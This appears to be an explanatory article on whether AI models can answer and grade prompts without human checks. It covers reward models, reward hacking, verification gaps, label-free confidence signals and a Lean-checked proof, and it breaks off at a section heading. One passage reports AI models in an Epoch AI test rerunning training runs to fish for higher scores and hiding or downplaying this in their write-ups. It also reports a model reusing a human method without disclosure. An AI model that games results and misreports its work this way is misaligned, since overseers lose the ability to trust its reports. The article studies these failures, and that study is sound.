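# Can AI models answer and grade any prompt without a human check?

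## What it means for models to answer and grade without a human check

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of human writing, then train it again to answer whatever a user types (the prompt). People traditionally set the standard for that second round by writing sample answers or picking the better of two. This is slow and expensive. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one human preference in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the price of the same judgement from a strong model at under a cent. Money may also be the smaller problem, because a person reading a million lines of complicated code may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one.

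Developers therefore give more and more of the grading to models. If they gave models all of it, a model would answer any kind of prompt, another model or another copy of the same one would grade the answer, and no person would check the result.

### One prompt taken through the loop

One model, the generator, writes one or more answers to a prompt, and a second model, the judge, scores each answer. The system then uses the scores either to choose the answer the user sees or to train the generator. Papers also call the generator a policy or a solver, and the judge a verifier or a grader. One model can fill both roles, as in self-rewarding models, which train on the scores they give their own answers.

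Lambert reprints a prompt that shows where this gets difficult. A museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on mysteries of the ancient world, each from a different culture and period, with a short account of its significance and puzzling origins. Suppose the generator writes four such lists. Many different lists would be acceptable, so there is no answer key, and the judge instead uses a rubric, a set of criteria for this one prompt that it marks as met or not. Lambert's example has five hard rules, such as exactly five artefacts, and five looser principles about clarity and engaging language. The simplest score is the share of criteria met. The system then either shows the curator the top-scoring list or adjusts the generator to make similar lists more probable. If the judge is wrong, showing the list risks one bad answer, while adjusting the generator carries the mistake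 into later answers as well.

None of the ten criteria is whether the artefacts exist. One mentions accuracy, but a judge that cannot look up an obscure object in a catalogue will probably grade accuracy on how the text sounds, so a list of five invented objects could score nine out of ten.

Harder prompts follow the same pattern. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) covers requests for a research plan. The ideal test would be to carry out the plan and look at the results, but the judge instead gets a rubric that the generator doesn't get, which makes checking a plan easier than writing one. The paper accepts imperfect scores so long as they point in the right direction for training. That standard is reasonable for training, where errors can average out over many plans, but poor for somebody about to spend a year on one plan.

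### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the wider problem of supervising an AI system whose outputs the supervisor cannot reliably check unaided. The emphasis has shifted since 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues) considered a designer who knows the right objective, or at least has some way to evaluate it, but cannot do so often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw out sweet wrappers and put aside a stray phone. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything would settle each case, but the robot cannot ask about every object, so its training has to rely mostly on signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether any dirt is visible.

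Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Supervision can take the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, and it has to stay reliable after models reach roughly human level, even if a model is acting to mislead. In this version of the problem, supervisors lack competence, which a larger budget does not fix. The curator's request is mostly a problem of the 2016 kind, because a specialist with a few days in a library could check five artefacts, but nobody will pay for that on every answer.

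Bowman and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which participants answered exam questions and timed reading questions with help from an unreliable chat assistant. Participants made the final decisions, and their answers were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the assistant's own. Debate and iterated amplification also began as ways to help a human supervisor. In debate, models argue against each other before a judge. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to models. Removing the person is a further step, because a method that helps human judges may not help model judges.

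### Where the reward comes from

Training the generator requires a numerical reward for each answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets this reward from a model of human preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank competing ones. They trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then used 31,000 prompts without human labels to train the language model GPT-3 to score well on the reward model. So even in RLHF, a model grades the answers in the final stage.

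The reward model has a limitation that matters for anyone who wants to read its scores as marks. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out, the usual version assumes that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Adding ten to every reward does not change the formula's result, so the scores can rank the four lists of artefacts but cannot show whether the best one is any good.

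Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, applies it to mathematics problems and to instructions that a program can test. The reward is the result of the check, minus a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. This does little for the curator, because a program can check that there are five artefacts but not whether the exhibition is good.

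In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judge supplies the preferences or the reward. The term comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, where a written list of principles guides the judge. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that RLAIF produced results comparable to RLHF on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and some improvement even when the judge was the same model as the generator before RLAIF training. Ordinary readers can judge answers on these tasks, so matching the results of human feedback is meaningful evidence there, but it is much weaker evidence about answers that human raters could not have assessed. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy with little bias, while model preferences have little noise and more bias. Collecting more data averages out noise but does not reduce bias.

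Whatever the source of the reward, an algorithm must use it to update the generator. A common choice is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples several answers to one prompt, scores them, and reinforces those above the group average, so it doesn't need a separate model trained to predict the expected score. Suppose the four lists meet 9, 7, 6 and 6 of the ten criteria. The average is 7, so training makes the first list more probable, leaves the second roughly alone and makes the last two less probable. The standard version also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. As Lambert notes, this gives extra weight to prompts whose answers scored nearly alike. If the judge is noisy, those small differences may be random error.

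### Reward hacking, and how to measure real gains

The GRPO calculation doesn't take into account why the first list scored 9. If it scored well because its artefacts are invented, and so have perfect mysteries, training will produce more invented artefacts. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward by exploiting errors in it, without the intended improvement. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and can earn that reward by closing its eyes.

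In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, across all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that it scores all behaviour equally. A useful judge that makes errors is therefore always hackable in principle. In practice, training reaches only some of those policies, and developers add a penalty that keeps the generator close to where it started. Liu and colleagues describe this as protection against a generator that exploits weaknesses in the reward model. The penalty limits how far training can go wrong, but it doesn't identify the judge's errors.

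A rising score from the judge is thus weak evidence of progress. To find out whether a method works, researchers use tasks with a known ground truth (the correct answer, established independently of the models) and often report the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) defines a measure for experiments in which a weak model supervises a strong one. It is the share of the gap that the strong model recovers between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. If those two scores are 60% and 90%, a strong model that scores 75% with weak supervision has recovered half the gap. When GPT-4 learned from the labels of a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language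 tasks, and nearly 80% with a training term that favoured its own confident predictions. Results were notably worse on predicting which chat answers people prefer, which is the task closest to grading open-ended prompts.

The measure's ceiling requires correct labels, so it can be computed only for tasks whose answers somebody could have checked anyway. Its value also depends on the choice of baseline and ceiling, so two papers' figures are comparable only if they use the same ones.

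### How much of the human is gone

"Without a human check" can describe several different arrangements. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five levels by what people still have to supply while the model is learning. The last column applies each level to the curator's request.

| Level | Source of the grade | Source of the prompts | The curator's request |
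|---|---|---|---|
| L0: per-instance human supervision | A human answer, preference or test for each prompt | People | The curator compares the lists herself |
| L1: human-grounded evaluation | A reusable judge that applies human criteria | People | A model marks every list against a rubric |
| L2: reward beyond human evaluation | The model's confidence, agreement between its answers, an available reference, or an outcome in an environment | Mostly people | Artefacts that recur across many lists earn reward |
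| L3: experience beyond human design | Any of the above | The system, within goals and limits that people set | A model invents new exhibition requests to practise on |
| L4: autonomous co-evolution | A judge that adapts along with the generator | The system, also adapting | Requests, grades and generator all change together |

The levels describe sources of supervision, and one system can draw on several. RLHF spans L0 and L1, since people supply the preferences and the reward model then reuses them. RLVR with an answer key belongs at L0 even if no person ever looks at an output, because somebody had to provide the key for each problem. This is the right way to count when estimating how far a system can grow, because every new problem needs a new key even though scoring is automatic.

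A higher level is not a better system, and Yang, Fu and colleagues do not claim that it is. They trace a new source of error to each step. Rewards based on confidence or agreement can reinforce mistakes that all the answers share, incomplete tests can favour unintended behaviour, and machine-made tasks may be invalid or far too easy. L2 would also suit the curator poorly, because artefacts that turn up in every list are likely to be famous and she asked for obscure ones. L1 is the natural level for a request like hers, so the result depends mostly on the judge and its criteria.

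Even at L4, people still set the objectives and safety constraints, provide the initial data and tools, and carry out independent audits. They also wrote most of the text on which the models first trained, and Burns and colleagues point out that this text already contains implicit human supervision. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) go further by envisioning a system that humans only start, and that then runs without ongoing annotation or correction. Evaluation is automatic too, because human evaluation does not keep up with the system's growth. This is a good reason not to have people check every answer, but a much weaker reason not to have them check a sample. If the judge and the generator drift together, the scores inside the loop can keep rising, and an audit against outside evidence would reveal the problem.

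### Producing an answer and knowing that it is good

Whether the system can answer any prompt is a separate question from whether anyone can know that the answer is good. Producing an answer is close to trivial, because a generator will return text for practically any prompt. A judge will also return a number for practically any text, so the loop can run without an answer key, as it would for the curator.

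The second is much harder, and a score from the judge does not settle it. According to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge without a reference answer measures how plausible an answer is, and a generator trained against such a judge finds wrong answers that the judge accepts. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it passed, was 0.719. It fell to 0.012 when the judge had to commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate's. This change takes little extra work, but it works only if the judge can answer the question and two answers can be compared. On the curator's prompt, the judge would list five artefacts of its own, and a mismatch with the generator's five would not show that the generator's were wrong.

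## Sorting prompts by what could show an answer to be wrong

Anyone building such a system needs to know in advance which of the judge's scores to trust. One way to find out is to suppose that an answer is wrong and ask what would reveal the error. The prompt's subject is a poor guide to this, since a program can check whether a poem has fourteen lines but not whether a mathematical idea is promising.

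### A sorting procedure

The table lists five questions to ask about a prompt, in order. The prompt belongs in the row of the first question answered yes, or in the last row if none is.

| Question | Example prompt | What could show an answer to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Can a program test the answer? | Write a function that turns Roman numerals into ordinary numbers | Running it on every numeral from 1 to 3,999 |
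| Will events settle it? | Will French unemployment be above 8% next June? | The official figure |
| Does it split into parts that a person or program can check? | Write a history of the Suez Canal, with sources | A date or quotation that does not match its source |
| Would a flaw be plain once somebody pointed it out? | Draft a lease that prevents subletting | A loophole, quoted from the draft |
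| Does it turn on taste or values? | Write a funny toast for my sister's wedding | The reaction of the people it is for |
| None of these | Would the First World War have happened if Franz Ferdinand had survived? | Only a fresh attempt at the same question |

The Roman numeral prompt is unusually easy to check because a program can try every numeral in normal use. Most tests cover only some inputs, so code can pass them all and still fail on an input that wasn't tested. Passing an automatic check therefore justifies trust only in the cases it covered.

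Evidence about a forecast arrives late, and one outcome is weak evidence about a probability. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the model may still have been right. The usual remedy is to average a score over many forecasts, which measures a forecaster fairly well but shows very little about any single forecast. One such score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Builders can avoid some of the delay by asking about events that have already happened, but only after the model's training data ends.

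A history with sources is easy to split into claims that can be checked separately, but small error rates add up. If each of 100 claims independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. Checking individual claims also misses omissions. A history of the canal could get every date right but never mention the Egyptian labourers who dug it.

The lease is harder to split into parts that can be checked separately, because two clauses that are harmless on their own may create a loophole together. Once somebody quotes the two together, a careful reader can see the problem. Finding a loophole proves that the draft is flawed, but the strength of a failed search as evidence depends on how thorough the search was. If half of all drafts contain a loophole, and a reviewer catches 60% of them with no false alarms, a draft that passes review still has a 29%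 chance of containing one.

Only the family's reaction can show whether the toast works. A judge can try to predict that reaction, and a builder could measure how often it succeeds, but success with one family may not carry over to another. On questions of value, people also disagree about whose reaction should count. On the Franz Ferdinand question, the judge has the same evidence as the generator and has to make the same judgement, so its verdict is only a second opinion. Some of these prompts will stay in the last row however capable the judge is, because theorists have proved that some computations have no short proof that a fast checker could verify.

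The row a prompt belongs in can also depend on the answer. For example, a prompt might ask whether a million-line program has a security hole. If the generator answers yes and supplies a working attack, a computer can check the answer by running the attack, but if it answers no, the judge has to search the whole program. Many prompts also belong in more than one row. The museum curator's request falls partly in the first row (the number of artefacts), partly in the third (whether they exist) and partly in the fifth (whether they are mysterious enough). Sorting the claims in an answer is therefore better than giving the whole prompt one label.

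### The generation-verification gap

Where no outside evidence is available, the system depends on a model's ability to recognise a good answer. This helps only if the model is better at choosing answers than at writing them. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define this difference, the generation-verification gap, as follows. Let Q(x, y) be the quality of answer y to prompt x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

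G = E[Q(x, y)], the expected quality of a single answer

V(N) = E[Q(x, y\*)], where y\* is the answer the model itself ranks first among N independent attempts

gap(N) = V(N) − G

The model has a gap, on that measure of quality, if gap(N) is above zero for some N.

Suppose each answer is either good (1) or bad (0) and 40% of the model's answers are good, so G = 0.4. With two attempts, both are good 16% of the time, both are bad 36% of the time, and one is good and the other bad 48% of the time. The choice matters only in the mixed case. If the model picks the good answer in 80% of mixed cases, V(2) = 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.544, and the gap is 0.144. Picking at random gives 0.4 and no gap. A model that picks the good answer in only 30% of mixed cases gets 0.304, and would do better to show its first attempt.

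For two attempts of this kind, the general formula is gap(2) = p(1 − p)(2a − 1), where p is the share of good answers and a is how often the model picks the good answer from a mixed pair. If the generator always gets a prompt wrong, p and the gap are both zero, and even a perfect judge can't help. Output can also be poor when the gap is positive. In the example, the model that chooses well still shows a bad answer 46% of the time.

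### Where researchers have measured it

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates three kinds of gap. The factual kind resembles the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. The computational kind comes from problems such as timetabling, where checking a solution seems much easier than finding one. The aesthetic kind appears when someone can recognise great prose but can't write it.

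To study facts, they taught eight open models invented ones, such as the cure for a fictional disease. Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. For a while, a model could score well above chance when asked whether a given cure was right, but close to zero when asked to name the cure. More training on the same facts usually closed the gap. Later training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models' ability to produce the original facts declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

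Commercial models showed a similar pattern on real facts. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. These percentages are not directly comparable, because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but almost no basketball scores. A fairer comparison is to imagine the model checking 100 of its own guesses at those rates. It would accept 40 of the 50 right guesses and 6 of the 50 wrong ones, so about 87% of the accepted guesses would be right, compared with 50% of all its guesses.

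That is probably too optimistic. The incorrect scores in the test were altered versions of the true ones, whereas a model's own mistakes are answers it already finds plausible. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether the models could choose among their own attempts. Song, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Mind the Gap* (2024) and found practically no gap on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions that people had typed into Google. The two results are compatible, because a model may be able to reject somebody else's error but not its own. If it never learned the fact, rereading its guess adds no information.

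Results on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, depended on how the researchers asked for the verdict. With a multiple-choice verdict, the relative gap was 7.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model but −6.1% for the 14-billion-parameter one, meaning that selection made the larger model's answers worse. When the larger model reasoned before giving a yes or no, its gap rose to 1.8%. A builder therefore has to measure the gap with the actual judging prompt rather than look it up by model and subject.

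For creative writing, Motwani and colleagues had two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair and pick the story that won most often. A much stronger model, GPT-5.2, then compared the picks with other stories for the same prompt. Choosing between two stories beat taking the first one, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. It was larger for the 8B model at every number. This is decent evidence that small models can recognise what GPT-5.2 considers a better story. It is less certain that readers would agree, although people preferred the 4B model's stories 70.5% of the time after it had trained on verdicts from a frozen copy of itself.

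Models can also be worse at judging answers than at producing them. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models produced the new answer and stopped producing the old one, but as judges they still accepted both. The researchers found signs of this in commercial models using the weekly Billboard music chart. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A system that relies on such a judge could produce a current answer and then approve an outdated one. More thinking time may not help, since extra reasoning made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

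The Franz Ferdinand question has no independent value for Q, so nobody can tell whether a model's pick is better than its first attempt.

### A proof that nobody had to read

An extreme case of trusting a result without reading it comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he was publishing before he had mastered the mathematics around it. A day later, the Lean community certified the proof as correct.

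This was possible because Lean breaks a proof into steps so small that a program can check each one against a few logical rules. That program, Lean's kernel, is short. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the arrangement is less circular than it sounds because programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The kernel also follows fixed rules, so a persuasive argument has no effect on it.

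The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four things that they confirmed:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem in the proof with the statement in Mathlib.
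- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms matter because a proof with an extra axiom could be assuming its conclusion. One independent kernel checked the entire proof in about 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Anthropic's own coding agent, but the verdicts came from the kernels, and other people reproduced the main results.

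### What Lean does not check

Machines can do three of the four checks, but not the check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement. The manual also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends stricter checks for them.

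Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a two-line example of a statement that compiles in Lean but is false. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all positive whole numbers a, b and c and every n of 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version written for natural numbers fails when a, b and c are all zero.

That mistake is fairly harmless, since no proof of a false statement should get past the kernel. A statement that is accidentally too easy is worse. If someone added the condition that a, b and c are equal and positive, the theorem would be trivial, since 2aⁿ never equals aⁿ. Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof, but of a statement nobody had asked about. If a generator writes the statements as well as the proofs, a reward for proofs that compile favours statements that are too easy.

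For the Riemann hypothesis this risk was small. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported a formal statement in Mathlib the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof. The risk is greater for the formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups announced by the company Axiom, because the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw Lean files next to a paper could easily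 assume it.

The Riemann proof therefore did involve human checking, most of it before the proof existed. People had carefully agreed on one statement, which let machines handle the 17 million lines.

### A result that researchers had to check by hand

Machine-learning research might look nearly as easy to check, because a new training method either raises a model's test scores or doesn't. In a test published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol's method achieved at best 35% of the human method's gain, and 15% after Epoch adjusted for how much it slowed training. Fable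 5's method brought no improvement.

The models' own write-ups gave a better impression. When the models got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Both recognised in their transcripts that this would inflate the result, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, then on average the best of ten runs of a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than the method is.

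Both models also overstated how new their methods were. They described the mechanisms at length but left out that the mechanisms had little effect or already existed. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, so a judge that checked them sentence by sentence could have passed them. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human paper in training, got the highest score by partly reimplementing that paper's method without disclosing this.

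Each of these claims could have been checked. A program could have measured the score on fresh runs, an experiment without the new mechanism could have shown whether the gain disappeared, and a search of earlier papers could have tested the novelty. Epoch's researchers had to go through the submissions themselves because the models had chosen which runs to report and how to describe them. Alpöge and Claude had no such choice because the statement was fixed in advance and the kernel checked the whole proof. Builders can copy part of this outside mathematics by writing down the claim and the test before the generator starts, and running the test where the generator can't influence it.

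### Answers for every prompt, checks for some

The system can answer prompts from every row of the table, but checking works well only in the first row. Checking is slow or partial in the next three rows, and in the last two it means predicting somebody's taste or giving a second opinion. A single accuracy figure for the whole system would hide these differences.

Attaching the evidence to each answer would be more useful. The curator could then see that her list has five artefacts, that four appear in a museum catalogue, that the search did not find the fifth, and that a model rated the writing highly. She would know which artefact to look up before printing the labels.

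## Using agreement between models as evidence

When no program or outside record can check an answer, agreement is the easiest remaining evidence to get. A builder can ask one model the same question many times, look at the probability the model assigned to its answer, or compare its answer with another model's. None of these methods needs labels, which are correct answers that someone has supplied. The strength of the evidence depends on why the answers agree.

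### Majority vote over one model's answers

Models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A system can take a majority vote by sampling, say, 50 answers and returning the most common one. The share of samples with this answer, known as self-consistency, can serve as a confidence score.

Voting reduces random error. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a majority vote over 5 samples is right 68% of the time, and a vote over 51 samples about 93%. If the model picks the right one only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 32% and 7% of the time. Extra samples give a better estimate of the model's most common answer, which helps only if that answer is correct.

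*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well self-consistency (how often a model's repeated answers to a question agree) predicts correctness on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and competition mathematics (AIME), using 265,000 samples collected by a graduate class of 53 people. The rank correlation between self-consistency and a correct majority answer was always positive, but ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1, the top-tier model of the three in the main test, was the worst case, and was slightly less accurate than the mid-tier GPT-4.1-mini on the same questions. At least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and some of the questions may have faulty answer keys. But in a smaller test of the newer Claude Opus 4.7, samples agreed that strongly on 88% of questions, and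 36% of those answers were wrong.

Some of this agreement came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer stayed the same on only 35% of questions, so a builder who uses multiple choice should shuffle the options between samples. Self-consistency was more useful for saving money, because stopping as soon as the samples reached a consensus took 60% fewer samples with the same error rate.

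### The model's own confidence

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, and its logarithm is the log-probability. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 make an answer with a probability of 0.45 and a log-probability of about −0.8. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the token probabilities anyway. The measure works poorly for long answers, because several good wordings of the same answer split the probability.

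Some training methods use the model's log-probability for an answer as the reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of these methods. In each round the model writes two answers to each of n prompts, and training favours the one to which the model already gave the higher probability, with a penalty for moving far from the previous version. The paper proves that, after enough rounds, the share of prompts on which the model has not yet concentrated its probability on its most probable answer shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. A single round can fail if the starting model spreads its probability thinly across answers, but the effect of a bad start fades exponentially with more rounds. The proof assumes, among other things, that the most probable answer always stays ahead of the runner-up by some fixed margin.

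The theorem measures learning by the answer the model already rates most probable, whether or not that answer is correct. The United States entered the Second World War in 1941, but suppose a model gives 60% to 1942 and 40% to 1941. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the ideal update squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The probability of 1942 then rises from 60% to 69%, 84% and 96% in three rounds, so the model becomes more certain without becoming more accurate. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They describe the later rounds as efficient learning, but the theorem uses the same measure for those rounds.

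Sharpening can still be worth doing. If a model's most common answer is right on 70% of questions but a randomly sampled answer is right on only 55%, sharpening can raise its accuracy from 55% to 70%. Accuracy can't rise further unless training changes which answers are most common. The same applies to systems that train on majority votes, such as R-Zero.

Training can also make a model worse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) points out that the usual theory treats each question separately, although the same model parameters are used for all of them. A habit that affects every answer, such as a preference for one number, is rewarded on every question at once and can come to dominate the model's answers. A model that answered "seven" to everything with 99% confidence would meet the standard in Fu and colleagues' theorem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*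 (2026) likewise found early success followed by collapse, though using small datasets prevented the collapse.

### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, compare a model's verdicts across many questions. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), labels a whole set of claims true or false and searches for labels that fit together. It gives a labelled set D this score:

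U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability, the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives to each claim's label when it is shown all the other labelled claims. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled true. The weight α, which multiplies P(D), starts at 50. At that weight, four labels that the model predicts with 90% probability together add about −21 to the score, while four that it predicts with 60% probability add about −102, so the first set scores much higher.

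Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the search goes one label at a time:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
3. Repair any contradictions by choosing the permitted labels with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

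The search can return to earlier claims, so it can recover from bad starting labels. Checking for contradictions also keeps the search from labeling every claim "true" just because that makes the labels very predictable. Without the check, the search nearly always ended with every claim labeled "true" when the task was to compare chatbot answers.

The researchers then trained models on these labels. The models reached 77.0% accuracy at checking school mathematics, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels, and 90.9% on common misconceptions, compared with 92.0%. At comparing chatbot answers, models reached 68.0% with ICM's labels and 65.5% with labels from human crowdworkers. ICM also reached about 80% at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, while people reached 60%. That last result matters most here because the model beat human judges on a task with known answers.

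Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model scored the assistants, though, so this is weaker evidence than the tests with answer keys.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for such results. Coherent labels are the ones the pretrained model finds jointly most likely, and pretraining has already taught it a lot about which claims go together. The method therefore brings out a concept the model already has. To show the method's limit, Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than chance at predicting this preference, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem suggested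 it.

The search can also find the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several label-free methods, including a relative of ICM that uses less compute, on politicians' statements and similar material. When the researchers asked for factual correctness, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched a statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. In another test, they added a note that some character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. The note lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The methods were also about as confident about political value statements as about arithmetic. A builder with no labels to compare against would see coherent verdicts and no sign of these problems.

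### Disagreement with a second model

A different model may not share the first one's mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the generator's answer without writing anything. At each token, the system records the probability p that the second model would have given it. For an answer of T tokens, cross-model perplexity is

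CMP = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p)

If the generator answers "1942" as a single token and the second model gives that token a probability of 5%, CMP is 20. If the probability is 80%, CMP is 1.25. A high value means the second model gave the answer a low probability. Cross-model entropy (CME), a related metric, measures how spread out the second model's probabilities are at each position, regardless of which token the generator wrote there.

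The study tested small models (at most 8 billion parameters) on exam questions (MMLU), trivia (TriviaQA) and school arithmetic (GSM8K). Its detection score, AUROC, is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher warning value than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages for pairs in which the second model was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the first.

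| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with source text | TriviaQA without it | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMP | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| CME | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Ask the second model if the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Compare with the second model's own answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Variation in meaning across 10 answers from the generator | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

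Across all model pairs on MMLU, CMP averaged 0.73, while the generator's own uncertainty averaged 0.59. On trivia without source text, the generator's uncertainty did slightly better than CMP, at 0.78 against 0.75. Asking the second model for a verdict was almost useless on three of the four tests. Having it answer the question takes more compute but worked far better, especially in arithmetic. The judge in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* also improved when it had to commit to its own answer.

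On MMLU, models of similar size from different families checked each other as well as a much stronger model did, and the size of the accuracy gap between the two models made no measurable difference. Models of similar size could still differ in ability. In the best example, which had an AUROC of 0.896, the second model answered 72% of questions correctly and the generator 56%. On TriviaQA, a stronger second model did help. The average AUROC was 0.78 when the accuracy gap was large and 0.59 when it was small. When Qwen-7B checked the almost equally accurate Mistral-7B on trivia, CMP scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to the two models lacking the same knowledge. They did not test a judge weaker than the generator.

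### Three judges with the same blind spot

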